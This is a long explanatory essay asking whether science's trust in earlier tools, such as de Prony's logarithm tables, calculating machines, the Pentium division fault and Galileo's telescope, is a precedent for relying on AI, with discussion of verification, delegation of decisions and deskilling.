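# Scientific Tools and AI: Is Past Dependence on Instruments a Precedent for Dependence on AI?

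## The argument from past tools, and the terms it needs

The argument from precedent is that science came to depend safely on earlier tools, so it can come to depend safely on artificial intelligence (AI). The earlier tools include printed mathematical tables, telescopes, particle detectors, electronic computers and the pocket calculator, which is the most familiar comparison. All of them do work that an unaided person would do far more slowly or not at all. AI is a loose term. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, use it for all computer tools that perform complex cognitive tasks, from chess engines and theorem provers, which follow exact rules, to large language models, which learn from large amounts of text how to produce more of it.

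In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Science already depends on devices that few of their users could build or check.
2. That dependence has, on balance, served science well.
3. AI is a device of the same kind.
4. Dependence on AI is therefore acceptable.

The argument depends most on its vaguest claim, that AI is a device of the same kind as earlier tools. A telescope and an adding machine have little in common except that people found ways to trust them. If earlier tools served science well because people could catch their errors, then an AI system belongs with them only where people can catch its errors too. Because the argument is an analogy, a reader may accept every premise and still reject the conclusion for a particular use.

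Klowden, who comes from the study of art, and Tao, a mathematician, call AI "a natural evolution of human tools" for creating, organising and spreading ideas. But trust came late in the precedents they pick. Students copied Wikipedia word for word into their assignments, and many teachers banned it. Academics later settled on treating it as a starting point for finding sources. Early aeroplanes crashed often, but air travel is now the safest way to cover long distances. Klowden and Tao expect AI to follow that path only if people act decisively to reduce its harms. Mathematicians first distrusted proofs that relied on long computer calculations, then accepted them once authors began publishing code that others could rerun and separating the computed parts from the rest. These cases support the modest form of the argument, that science *can come to* depend safely on a new tool, but they don't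 justify depending on a tool before anyone has worked out the rules for using it.

### Believing what one cannot check

Few critics dispute that scientists depend on devices they could neither build nor check. The usual vocabulary for this dependence comes from philosophy. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) described a layperson, B, who believes a statement because B has good reasons to think that an expert, A, has good reasons to believe it. B has evidence only about A and whether A has carried out the necessary inquiry, not about the statement itself. B may lack the training to repeat that inquiry, judge its merits or even follow it. Hardwig still thought the belief was rational, because someone who insisted on checking everything personally would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs.

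Experts are in the same position inside their own fields. Hardwig's main example was a particle physics article with 99 authors, on charmed particles, a short-lived kind of matter. The experiment was part of a series that cost perhaps $10 million. Building the equipment and improving the accelerator at Stanford took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups then went through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 that involved charm. Hardwig noted that many of the authors would not know how a given number in the article came about. Neither the experimentalists who ran the experiment nor the theoreticians who might revise their theories because of it were competent to design, build and maintain the apparatus.

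Here, epistemic dependence means believing something on the word of a person or the reading of a device without being able to check the grounds oneself. Hardwig wrote about people, and extending the term to instruments changes what counts as a good reason for trust. A physicist trusts a colleague because the colleague has done the inquiry. Since a thermometer does no inquiry, people trust it through calibration, which means comparing its readings with known values, such as the temperature of melting ice, to learn how far to rely on it elsewhere.

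Hardwig also held that a chain of appeals to authority is sound only if it ends with somebody who has the evidence, a condition that the argument from precedent tends to leave out. In the charm experiment, no single author understood everything, but the collaborators and the people who built their equipment did between them. Hardwig suggested that in such cases the knower may be the community rather than any one member. So even when few users can check a device, somebody may still be able to. A critic can accept these facts about particle physics and reply that, for some AI outputs, the chain of trust never reaches a person. A related worry is bias or bad faith, which Hardwig observed matters less to an expert's peers than to laypeople, because peers can test the expert's arguments, while laypeople can only ask about the expert's motives. A scientist who cannot test an AI system's output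 is in the layperson's position with respect to that output.

### What delegation costs

The premise that dependence has served science well includes the words "on balance", so it already allows for some drawbacks. Stevance described several of them in January 2026 in *Computers can help us to do science, but they can’t understand it*. She is an astrophysicist at Oxford who builds recommendation software for sky surveys, and she does not object to delegation itself. She accepts that scientists have long handed tasks and decisions to computers, and that some discoveries are faster and bigger as a result. But she argues that delegation always has drawbacks, which scientists should weigh against the benefits each time.

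Some of the burden of using a complex method falls on later scientists. Stevance calls the highly specific knowledge needed to understand all of a method's caveats "intellectual debt". The more elaborate the method, the harder it is for colleagues to reproduce a result or see where it fails. Depending on a supplier adds another risk. A company that rents out an AI research assistant may raise its price, withdraw the version a project relied on, or close, and the scientist may lose years of publicly funded work. Stevance follows three rules in response. She counts software as open only if the data behind it are open too, because otherwise nobody else can reproduce a model's training. She starts with the simplest tool that might work and stops there if it does. She also distrusts whatever she does not understand, so she tries to make working methods fail and reports where they break.

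She also gives an example of what happens when standards slip. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted papers containing more than 100 citations invented by language models. The conference's board replied that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. This is fair, since a bad reference does not make a sound experiment unsound. But as Hardwig pointed out, most footnotes that cite other work are appeals to authority, so readers who rely on an invented reference are trusting a source that does not exist.

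Stevance argues that the benefits of past tools depended on habits of openness and testing, which scientists can drop while keeping the tools. This objection is compatible with earlier tools having done science more good than harm, which makes it harder to answer by citing history.

### Whether AI is the same kind of device

Most serious critics dispute the claim that AI is like past tools. Klowden and Tao place AI in the long line of human tools, but they also give these critics some support by describing a break from earlier technologies. Those technologies, they write, mostly affected secondary aspects of a profession. The printing press changed how ideas spread but left people to come up with them, and typesetting software and the internet did much the same for mathematicians. Modern AI can automate large parts of the creative work itself, including proofs and scientific theories, with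 far less human oversight. They say this results in an "unprecedented decoupling" between the outward form of an intellectual product and the thinking that used to be necessary to make it.

The break is less clean than they suggest, because computers were already helping to create results, and not only to circulate them, seventy years ago. In the summer of 1953, the physicists Enrico Fermi and John Pasta and the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Mary Tsingou used MANIAC, an early electronic computer at Los Alamos, to model a chain of masses joined by slightly irregular springs. They expected the energy to spread evenly along the chain, but it spread, returned to where it had started, and then spread again. In *Science Needs Scientists*, Georgescu dates the birth of computational physics to this result because it was an unexpected discovery made purely by computing. A decade later, the Cambridge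 mathematicians Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer arrived at one of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics by studying numbers from another early computer.

Georgescu, a physicist who studies the history of her field, nevertheless finds something new in AI, which she calls "integration", the combining of large amounts of very different information. She distinguishes it from three other kinds of help that instruments give. They can extend a sense that people already have, as a telescope does (extrapolation), turn one sort of signal into another, such as sound into an image (conversion), or detect things that no human sense registers, such as magnetic fields (augmentation). In her example of integration, an AI tool takes a telescope's record of a newly found planet, works out the likely make-up of its atmosphere, compares that with existing records, runs simulations and enters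 the planet in a catalogue. Scientists already do each of these steps separately, and AI is an ordinary improvement for any one of them. When one system does them all, the scientist who receives the conclusion may struggle to trace how the evidence led to it. Earlier devices extended what scientists could see or calculate, whereas integration, Georgescu writes, "may increasingly determine what they conclude".

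Philosophers, following Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulation, call a process opaque when a person cannot follow its steps. Sometimes there are too many steps. Anyone who can do arithmetic could check a single line of a large simulation, but nobody could work through all of it. Humphreys thought that sheer speed leads to a point where "the quantitatively different becomes the qualitatively different". In other cases the steps do not correspond to human concepts. A neural network, the type of program behind current language models, reaches its answer through arithmetic on a vast set of numbers adjusted by training, few of which stand for anything a human expert would recognise. By contrast, DENDRAL, a 1965 program that worked out a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum, applied rules that human experts had supplied, so an expert could in principle see why it gave a particular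 answer. Twentieth-century science has many precedents for processes with too many steps to follow, but fewer for processes whose steps do not match human concepts.

People can sometimes confirm that a result is correct without understanding the process that produced it. When the AI program AlphaProof solved problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, its proofs contained redundant and inexplicable steps, but software that checks formal proofs confirmed that they were correct. The software was an independent check, a test that does not share the likely errors of the process behind the result. Klowden and Tao base their practical advice on this kind of verification. They distinguish "blue team" work, which generates new content, from "red team" work, which tests it, and consider it unsafe to use present AI to generate anything that the people or programs on the red team cannot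 verify. On that view, dependence on AI is acceptable only where its results can be verified, which is a much more limited conclusion than the one the argument from precedent is meant to support.

Formal verification can still miss a mistake in how a problem is formulated. Fermat's last theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Klowden and Tao imagine an AI system that wrongly allows zero. It could then produce a formally certified proof that the theorem is false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Every step would pass the checker, so somebody who knew what the theorem was about would have to notice the mistake.

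### Tasks and decisions

The zero example points to a distinction between delegating a task and delegating a decision, which the word "tool" tends to obscure. Delegating a task means handing over the execution of work whose goal and test of success a person has already fixed. A decision is delegated when the choice handed over is one that no person has settled in advance by a rule, or one that takes effect without a person reviewing it. The four scientists at Los Alamos delegated a task, even though its result was surprising, because they chose the chain of springs, wrote down the equations and worked out what the returning energy meant.

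Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew a similar line in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. According to a summary of the book by the Social Science Research Council's Just Tech, he distinguished deciding, a computation that somebody can eventually program, from choosing, which comes from judgement and takes in things outside mathematics, such as emotion. (His terms differ from the ones defined above. A "decision" in his sense, with the rule already fixed, would usually count as a delegated task.) The encyclopaedia article *Joseph Weizenbaum* adds that he considered defining a task, and choosing the criteria for calling it complete, a creative act that rests on human values. A person who sets a computer to make decisions that people used to make has therefore already made a choice, and its consequences are not neutral.

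Weizenbaum's criticism, unlike Georgescu's and Stevance's, does not depend on how well the machine performs. He allowed that artificial intelligence might be possible but held that computers should never make important decisions, because they would always lack compassion and wisdom. He therefore rejects the argument's conclusion whether or not its premises hold. It is unclear how far his objection applies to research. Compassion obviously matters in a hospital or a court, but it has little to do with sorting star images. Research does constantly require judgement, in the plainer sense of choosing or assessing where no agreed rule settles the answer, as when a scientist picks a question or decides that a strange reading deserves a second look.

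Real systems rarely fall wholly on one side. Engineers had long ranked automation on a single scale of ten levels, from full human control to full automation. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into four stages that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. They stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. They therefore advised designers to judge a system first by its effects on the people who work with it, including their workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then by its reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

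Stevance looks for exploding stars, which remain visible for only a few days or weeks. The ATLAS survey photographs the sky night after night and records about a billion bright sources, whereas the naked eye can see only a few thousand on a dark night. Machines do nearly all the work of acquiring this information. In the analysis, software compares each new image with an older one and flags whatever has changed. Stevance estimates that comparing a single night's images by eye would take her a year. Despite its scale, this is still a delegated task, because astronomers have set the goal of finding new points of light, and a person can look at any flagged pair of images and see whether the new light is there.

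A person or a program must then choose which objects to follow up, because more objects change than astronomers can follow up. If a program ranks the candidates and an astronomer reads the list and picks the targets, the program has given advice. If the program instead sends every candidate above a certain score to a second telescope and nobody looks at the others, the astronomers have delegated the decision, even if the ranking software is identical. An unfamiliar kind of explosion with a low score will then fade before anyone learns of it. In a common intermediate case, the list has thousands of entries and an astronomer reads only the first fifty. The astronomer officially chooses the targets, but the program's ranking has already excluded everything below the fiftieth entry. Carrying out the action, by turning the second telescope towards the target, is the easiest stage to automate and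 the least interesting once the choice is made.

### Three questions for any tool

The stages suggest asking what people handed over to a particular tool before treating it as a precedent. "Calculation" or "observation" is too coarse an answer, since the same instrument can collect data in one laboratory and select which data to keep in another. A long record of safely delegating tasks is little evidence that people can safely delegate decisions.

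Who could tell when the tool was wrong, and how? The check may be a second instrument, a calculation by another method, a known case for calibration, or a colleague who has the evidence. Its independence matters, and so does its timing, because some errors destroy the evidence that would have exposed them, as the vanished explosion shows.

Deskilling is the loss of an ability, in a person or a whole profession, after a machine takes over the work that used it. People don't always lose a skill when machines surpass them. No grandmaster has beaten the best chess engines for decades, yet people still play chess well and train with the engines. Klowden and Tao are more worried about students who turn to AI almost immediately for their coursework and get correct answers without building the skill. The loss matters beyond the classroom because the people who must notice a machine's errors often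 need the same ability they no longer have to practise.

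## Calculation: from human computers to the pocket calculator

Until the middle of the twentieth century, the word "computer" usually meant a person whose job was to calculate. *Any ciphers with your supper, sir?* (Hoare, 2005), a review of David Alan Grier's history *When Computers Were Human*, explains that scientists needed such people to work out what a proposed law predicted, so that they could compare the prediction with observation. An astronomer who looked up a logarithm was relying on a stranger's arithmetic long before machines could do it. Scientists later came to depend on calculating machines in the same way, and several methods that people had devised for catching one another's mistakes carried over to the machines.

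### De Prony's tables

In the 1790s revolutionary France introduced decimal measures, including a decimal division of the right angle. Existing trigonometric tables did not fit the new system, so the government asked Gaspard de Prony, the engineer who directed the national land survey, to produce new ones. It also wanted logarithms of every whole number up to 200,000, to at least 14 decimal places. A table of logarithms lets a user multiply two numbers by looking up their logarithms, adding them and finding the number whose logarithm is the sum.

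In *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, a talk he gave in 1824, de Prony recalled that he could not hope to live long enough to finish the tables by the older methods. He said he then opened a copy of Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* in a bookshop, found the chapter on the division of labour in pin-making, and decided to "manufacture my logarithms as one manufactures pins". Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, is unsure how much of this is true. For example, de Prony said he was teaching at the École Polytechnique at the time, but the school did not yet exist.

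De Prony divided the work among three groups. About five mathematicians, including Adrien-Marie Legendre, chose the formulas and worked out some fundamental numbers. Seven or eight calculators, who knew enough mathematics to turn formulas into figures, wrote the top line of each large sheet. The computers then filled in the other 99 lines by adding and subtracting, doing 900 to 1,000 sums a day. Hardly any of them understood the theory behind the work. The finished tables contained about 2.3 million numbers, and de Prony estimated that his staff had calculated at most 1 per cent of these directly from formulas.

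He put the number of computers at 70 or 80, and in a later account at between 150 and 200, but Roegel thinks there were probably never more than 20 or 25. The project needed roughly 400,000 results, each calculated twice. If each computer produced 100 correct results a day, 16 people could have finished in 500 days. In a 1795 letter asking for a raise, a computer named Louis Saget claimed to calculate 200 logarithms a day. In the popular story, the computers were hairdressers who had lost their customers when the Revolution changed the fashion, but Roegel suspects that this was true of only two or three.

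The computers' work was delegated in the strict sense that other people had chosen the formula, supplied the starting numbers and decided how to recognise a mistake. The computers only had to add correctly and did not need to know what a logarithm was.

### The method of differences

The method of differences made this division of labour possible by replacing multiplication with repeated addition. For example, the formula *x*² + *x* + 41 gives 41, 43, 47, 53 and 61 when *x* is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting each value from the next gives the first differences, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Subtracting each of those from the next gives the second differences, which are always 2.

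A person who knows only the last value, the last first difference and the constant 2 can continue the table indefinitely without squaring anything. The next first difference is 8 + 2 = 10, so the next value is 61 + 10 = 71. The first difference after that is 10 + 2 = 12, so the value is 71 + 12 = 83. A formula that includes a cube needs one more column, because its third differences are constant. Each higher power adds another column.

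The differences of a logarithm never become exactly constant, but over a short stretch of the table, differences of a high enough order change so little that treating them as constant does not affect the decimals the table has to show. The approximation gets worse further down the page, so the computers needed a fresh starting line for each sheet.

Differences also expose mistakes. Suppose someone copying the table miswrites the entry for *x* = 3 as 53 + *e*, where *e* is the error. In the table below, each difference is beside the later of the two numbers used to calculate it.

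| *x* | Value | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | | |
| 1 | 43 | 2 | |
| 2 | 47 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 + *e* | 6 + *e* | 2 + *e* |
| 4 | 61 | 8 − *e* | 2 − 2*e* |
| 5 | 71 | 10 | 2 + *e* |
| 6 | 83 | 12 | 2 |

The error changes three consecutive second differences by *e*, −2*e* and *e*. If the copyist wrote 54 instead of 53, the column reads 2, 3, 0, 3, 2 instead of all 2s. The value 54 looks plausible by itself, and the error shows only when it is compared with its neighbours. From the differences, a checker can see that something is wrong, find the line and work out the correction without going back to the formula.

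A slip made while building the table has a different effect. If a computer adds 47 and 6 and gets 54, every later value will also be 1 too high. A slip of 1 in the column of first differences makes the values wrong by 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. Either way, the last value on the sheet will be wrong. Babbage (1832), in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures*, wrote that de Prony's calculators could verify the computers' work without repeating it or even looking at all of it. He did not explain how, but comparing the last value with one calculated separately from the formula would catch a single slip of this kind.

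The method checks only whether the values in a table are consistent with each other, so someone still has to make sure that they are the right values. For example, the formula *x*² + *x* + 42 has exactly the same differences as *x*² + *x* + 41, so a table that starts from 42 by mistake will pass the test on every line.

### Checking twice and checking independently

De Prony's computers did every calculation twice, in two separate workshops, so that the results could be checked against each other. Nevil Maskelyne, the British Astronomer Royal, had already used a similar arrangement for the *Nautical Almanac*, a set of astronomical tables for navigators that first appeared in 1767. According to *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* (Daston, 2017), Maskelyne sent each month's calculations to both a computer and an "anti-computer", and a third person, the comparer, looked for disagreements.

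This works well for catching slips of the pen, because two people working apart are unlikely to make the same slip in the same place, but it can't catch a mistake in the material they were both given. Roegel concludes that de Prony's calculators and computers each worked in two sections, but that the mathematicians probably did not. The mathematicians sometimes devised two different formulas for the same quantity. Where they did not, both sections could have reproduced the same wrong number.

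*Remarks on the Great Logarithmic and Trigonometrical Tables* describes a more independent procedure for a later table of the logarithms of numbers up to ten thousand, given to 28 places. Its compiler calculated every logarithm in two ways by connecting each prime number with two distinct sets of other primes, so a mistake in one calculation would not normally recur in the other.

De Prony also worried about copying errors. When a minister asked for a portable edition with fewer decimals, de Prony had his workshops calculate new tables rather than copy from the large ones. He said that they finished the work, in duplicate, in nine days. Roegel thinks the workshops must at least have taken the starting values from the large tables, and may have recalculated only some of the rest.

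It is less clear how much anyone depended on the large tables. The printer, Firmin Didot, had set more than 500 pages when the collapse of the revolutionary paper currency forced him to stop, and the government abandoned the project in the 1830s. The tables stayed in manuscript and were useful mainly for checking other people's tables. The astronomer Jean-Baptiste Delambre, for example, checked a rival set of decimal tables against them before it went to press.

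### Replacing the computers

De Prony claimed, without giving counts, that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the computers with "the most limited intelligence". This was a convenient belief for a manager hiring people for simple work. Roegel found that the work was less simple than it looked, because de Prony's instructions left a good deal unspecified. But the remark impressed the English mathematician Charles Babbage, who reasoned that if people could calculate well without thinking, a machine could take their place.

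Babbage asked readers to imagine three clocks, A, B and C, each with one hand and a bell. Pulling a clock's string makes it strike the number its hand points to. Each stroke of C moves B's hand forward by one, and each stroke of B moves A's hand forward by one. If A starts at 1, B at 3 and C at 2, and someone repeatedly pulls the strings in that order, A strikes the square numbers. In the first round, A strikes 1, B strikes 3 and moves A to 4, and C strikes 2 and moves B to 5. In the second, A strikes 4, and B strikes 5 and moves A to 9. B holds the first difference between the squares, and C holds the second difference, which is constant. Babbage designed his Difference Engine to do the same with gears, and he expected it to replace all of de Prony's lowest group.

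He kept the mathematicians and calculators, who would still choose a formula, convert it into starting numbers and supervise the machine. Daston argues that the calculators in the middle deserve more attention than they usually get, because they broke a difficult formula into steps that someone else could follow without understanding the formula. She sees their work as a precursor to computer programming.

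The calculator is the standard example of a tool that nobody needs to worry about, but it took about a century to earn that reputation. Historians usually say that Babbage wanted to get rid of errors in printed tables, according to *Automatic Computation*, but he never finished his engine. A French businessman, Thomas de Colmar, invented a simpler machine, the Arithmometer, in 1820. It was the first calculating machine robust enough to sell, but few people used it before the 1870s, and the insurance companies that bought it complained that it kept breaking down. Daston reports that people often had to check the results of such machines by hand, and that automatic calculation became a byword for accuracy only in the 1920s, thanks to better design and more precise manufacture.

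Even then, calculating by machine took a lot of human work. In 1928 Leslie Comrie, who became superintendent of the *Nautical Almanac* in 1930, wanted the office to lease a Hollerith punched-card machine to calculate the Moon's positions. The estimated cost was £607, compared with £500 a year for the old method, and someone would have to punch twelve million figures onto 300,000 cards. Previously the office had told one man with a master's degree to "Do the Moon Transit", and he returned four or five months later with pages ready for the printer. After mechanisation the same job occupied six or seven people, who needed 100 to 120 sets of instructions. Preparing and supervising the work took 20 or 30 per cent of the total effort. Comrie's methods still cut costs by at least a fifth, largely because the operators were young women on low wages.

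The machines did not reduce the operators' mental strain much either. A 1931 French psychological study found that one calculation on a railway company's machine took sixteen steps, from inserting the paper to clearing the numbers, and that the operator had to keep checking both the machine and the entries. The entries needed checking because even an accurate machine gives a wrong total when a number is entered incorrectly.

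### What disappeared with the human computer

Daston dates the period in which people and calculating machines shared this work from about 1870 to at least the early 1960s. According to Digital Seams' *Computers that used to be human*, human computers, most of them women by then, still worked beside electronic ones in the 1960s. The occupation then died out. Plenty of evidence supports describing its end as the removal of drudgery. In 1837, for example, computers working on the return of Halley's Comet rebelled against an extra hour of overtime, complaining that their normal hours of "oppressive and tedious" calculation were already more than enough.

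For some people, however, the job had been a way into science. Edwin Dunkin started at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich in 1838, aged seventeen, and worked from eight in the morning until eight at night. He also took turns observing the sky, and eventually became president of the Royal Astronomical Society. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb, who had largely taught himself mathematics, also began as a computer. The New Atlantis describes calculation at Greenwich as factory work, and quotes Grier's comparison with the stern, clock-ruled room in Dickens's *Hard Times*. Daston disputes the factory description, pointing out that the division of labour at Greenwich was loose and that computers had real chances of promotion.

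Those chances had already shrunk before electronic computers arrived. Edwin's father, William, had calculated for the *Almanac* at home in Cornwall until the office moved the work to London in 1831, and he regretted his loss of independence for the rest of his life. A century later the *Almanac*'s machine operators worked under close supervision. Comrie saw no reason to bar women from becoming assistants, but he recommended reserving the two most senior posts for men. Managers chose these arrangements, which the use of adding machines did not require.

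The public lost a skill as well. In the 1890s the French psychologist Alfred Binet tested people famous for mental arithmetic and compared one of them with four cashiers from the Bon Marché department store. The best cashier beat the famous calculator at multiplying by small numbers, although he did better than all four cashiers on longer problems. Shop work had evidently trained ordinary people to a very high standard. Daston writes that mental calculation has now almost disappeared as a widespread practice, even in classrooms.

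This is clear deskilling, but scientists could still judge the results of calculation. They could compare two machines, work a small case on paper or reverse an operation to see if it returned the starting number. The skill that faded was calculating quickly and accurately over thousands of repetitions. Checking a result depends more on knowing what the numbers are for and roughly how large the answer should be, and a person can keep that knowledge without being able to calculate quickly.

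### The Pentium fault

By the 1990s people seldom suspected a computer's arithmetic. In March 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, added a machine with Intel's new Pentium chip to the computers he was using to study prime numbers. He was interested in twin primes, pairs such as 29 and 31 that differ by two. The reciprocals of all the twin primes (1/29, 1/31 and so on) add up to a finite total, which mathematicians know only roughly.

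Nicely (2011), in *Pentium FDIV flaw*, explains that he built several checks into the project. His program recalculated already published quantities, including the number of primes below various limits. It also calculated each reciprocal twice, once with the chip's floating-point unit (the circuit that handles numbers with fractional parts) and once with software that worked to many more decimal places.

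On 13 June Nicely's count of the primes below 20 trillion disagreed with the published figure. He assumed the mistake was his and spent the summer searching some 3,000 lines of code. He found a fault in the compiler, the software that translated his program into instructions for the machine. He worked around it, rewrote parts of the program and started again. On 4 October he noticed that the Pentium's sum of reciprocals differed from the sum on a computer with an older Intel chip, the 486. He repeatedly narrowed the range until he had traced the difference to one pair of twin primes, 824,633,702,441 and 824,633,702,443. The Pentium gave the wrong answer when it divided 1 by either of them.

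The high-precision software should have revealed this sooner, but it used the floating-point unit for some steps. Its answers were therefore slightly wrong too, and the two totals agreed closely enough to look normal. The older chip was a better check because it did not contain the faulty circuit.

Nicely then ruled out other explanations. The error appeared on a second Pentium with a different motherboard, in another programming language and in a spreadsheet. It disappeared when he switched off the floating-point unit. A 486 computer that moved data in the same way as his Pentium did not show the error. On 22 October he tried a third Pentium, on display in an office supply shop, and found the same error. He told Intel two days later, and when the company had offered no explanation by 30 October, he emailed people who had access to other Pentiums. An Intel manager later told him that the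 company had already noticed the problem in its own tests.

The best-known example of the fault came from Tim Coe, a chip designer in California. MathWorks' *Pentium Division Bug Revisited* describes how he looked at a list of reciprocals that the chip got wrong, worked out which method of division Intel must have used and predicted a large error in 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727. Coe did not own a Pentium, so he drove to a computer shop and tried the division on a demonstration model. The correct answer is 1.33382045, to eight decimal places, and the Pentium gave 1.33373907. The chip was supposed to be far more precise, but its answer was wrong from the fifth significant digit onwards.

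The errors came from a table built into the chip. The Pentium divided by a method resembling long division, adding two binary digits to the answer at each step, and it looked those digits up in the table. Five entries that should have contained +2 were missing. Two centuries after de Prony, an error in a table was still causing mistakes in calculation.

Anyone could confirm Coe's example with a simple calculator. In an introduction to Coe's *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug*, the programmer Andrew Schulman did the division on a $19.95 pocket thesaurus that included an eight-digit calculator. It gave 1.3338204. To check the result, he multiplied it by 3,145,727 and got 4,195,834.8, which is as close to the original number as eight digits allow. The same test on the Pentium leaves a discrepancy of 256.

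Finding the fault without such an example was much harder. Intel estimated that it affected about one in 8.77 billion random divisions, so someone who tested a thousand would have had roughly one chance in nine million of seeing it. Intel and IBM published conflicting assessments of how much the fault would matter. Nicely largely agreed with Intel that most users would never notice it, and he thought a wrong result on a Pentium was at least a thousand times more likely to come from software than from the chip. Public anger still forced Intel to offer replacements, and in January 1995 the company announced a $475 million charge.

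Once engineers understood the fault, they could work around it. It occurred only with divisors in five narrow ranges. MathWorks and its collaborators wrote software that detected divisors in those ranges and multiplied both the dividend and the divisor by 15/16 before dividing. This moved the divisor out of the affected range without changing the quotient.

The episode supports the argument from precedent up to a point. Nicely could not inspect the circuits in his computer, but he did not need to, because division has a definite answer that can be checked on other machines. But he found the error only because he had kept an older machine running and compared the results. He advised doing important calculations twice, preferably with different chips, operating systems and programs. Most Pentium owners had no such way to check their results, but they benefited from his comparison.

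### Why a language model is not a calculator

When pocket calculators reached classrooms in the 1970s, some people feared that pupils would lose their intellectual skills, and others hoped that they would learn more efficiently. Large language models have revived both reactions. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, because both tools can save labour and can let a pupil produce an answer without practising the skill the exercise was meant to teach.

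Taggart Tech's blog post *It's Not a Damned Calculator* (2025) argues against comparing AI to a calculator. A calculator does the arithmetic, but its user has to understand the problem well enough to know what to calculate. Its output, such as "4.8", can't be submitted as a piece of research, whereas someone who knows nothing about a subject can ask a language model for a finished essay or legal brief and submit it unchanged.

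The post's own exception weakens its contrast. In a class where pupils only work through sums, the calculator's output is the homework. The teacher has already posed the problem, and the pupil can succeed without understanding it. The difference is therefore in how much of the problem someone has settled before the machine starts.

A chemist dissolves 5 grams of salt to make 250 millilitres of solution and wants to know its concentration. With a calculator, she has to decide to divide 5 by 250, which gives 0.02 grams per millilitre. If she divides 250 by 5 instead, the calculator correctly displays 50, but that is not the concentration. She could instead describe the situation to a language model and let it choose the calculation. The model would then perform both the step that de Prony gave to his calculators and the one he gave to his computers. Connecting the model to a calculator program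 would prevent errors in the division, but the model could still choose the wrong division.

This example still has one right answer, which the chemist can check in a few seconds. But if she asks the model which earlier studies of the salt deserve her attention, no rule fixes the correct list. The output depends on what counts as relevant, how much weight a small study should have and when to stop looking. If she bases her next experiment on the list without looking further, she has delegated a decision, and she has no check like multiplying back to reveal that an important study is missing.

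Taggart Tech's further claim that only an expert can meaningfully disagree with a model's output is too strong. A newcomer can check whether a cited paper exists, and can run a program to see if it does what it should. The claim is much more convincing for questions of interpretation. If it holds there, people need expertise to challenge the model, but they become experts by doing the kind of work they may now hand to it, a circle that calculators mostly avoid.

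The older methods of checking also don't fully carry over to language models. Asking the same model a question twice resembles using de Prony's two workshops. Disagreement is a useful warning, but the answers may agree only because both contain the same mistake from training. The Pentium's fault was unusually easy to pin down once Nicely had found it, because every affected chip gave the same wrong answer to the same division. A language model's output is usually partly random, so an error may disappear when someone tries to reproduce it. Engineers also listed the Pentium's five dangerous ranges, but no one can make such a list of the questions a model will get wrong.

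Scientists can still use a language model as a calculator. A scientist who asks it to convert units, or to solve an equation whose solution she will substitute back in, has defined the problem herself and can check the answer. The history of calculation is good evidence that this kind of dependence can be safe, but it provides very little evidence about whether scientists can safely depend on the same model for a request such as "tell me what matters in these results".

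## Telescopes, microscopes and AlphaFold: trusting what cannot be seen directly

Anyone can check a division by multiplying, but in 1610 nobody had a similar check on a telescope that showed four moons around Jupiter, because the moons were visible only through a telescope. Observers had to decide whether the moons were real or produced by the instrument, and at first they had little besides other telescopes to help them.

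### Galileo's telescope

The telescope became widely known in the autumn of 1608, after Hans Lipperhey, a spectacle-maker from Middelburg, demonstrated one in The Hague. Galileo Galilei, then a professor of mathematics at Padua, began making his own the following summer. People could easily test such an instrument on Earth. In August 1609 Galileo had Venetian senators look out to sea through his telescope from the city's bell towers. By his account, they saw ships that nobody could make out with the naked eye until at least two hours later, so they could check what the telescope showed by waiting for the ships to arrive.

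People could check a telescope's view of a distant ship by waiting for the ship to arrive, but they could not check its view of Jupiter that way. Many philosophers also believed that the heavens were made of a different substance from anything on Earth, so the telescope's success with ships did not show that it would be reliable for the sky. Martin Horky, a Bohemian mathematician in Bologna, made this objection after trying Galileo's telescope in April 1610. He wrote to Johannes Kepler, the imperial mathematician in Prague, that it worked wonderfully on things below but deceived in the sky, where he had seen single stars appear double.

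Horky was the assistant of Giovanni Antonio Magini, a rival of Galileo's who had invited guests to look through the telescope. Van Helden, Dupré and colleagues (2010), in *The origins of the telescope*, call this viewing the most telling episode in the resistance to Galileo's discoveries. Galileo saw two of the moons on 24 April and all four on the 25th, but others saw none, or claimed to. Magini argued that the moons were an optical illusion, and Horky published an attack on Galileo soon afterwards.

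The guests may well have been honest. Galileo had made 60 or 100 main lenses and judged only a handful good enough to show his discoveries. His telescope magnified about 20 times, and its field of view was so narrow that it took in only part of the Moon. The image shifted when the observer's eye moved, a heartbeat could shake the tube, and beginners had only a few minutes each. Biagioli, in *Replication or Monopoly?*, adds that early telescopes produced double images, coloured fringes and blurs, so a person who looked briefly had legitimate reason to think the moons were artefacts of the instrument.

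According to Wootton's *Galileo's telescopes*, Galileo offered viewings in five Italian cities, but some of the people he invited refused to look at all. One was his friend Cesare Cremonini, the highest-paid academic in Italy, who considered an optical instrument irrelevant to questions about the cosmos.

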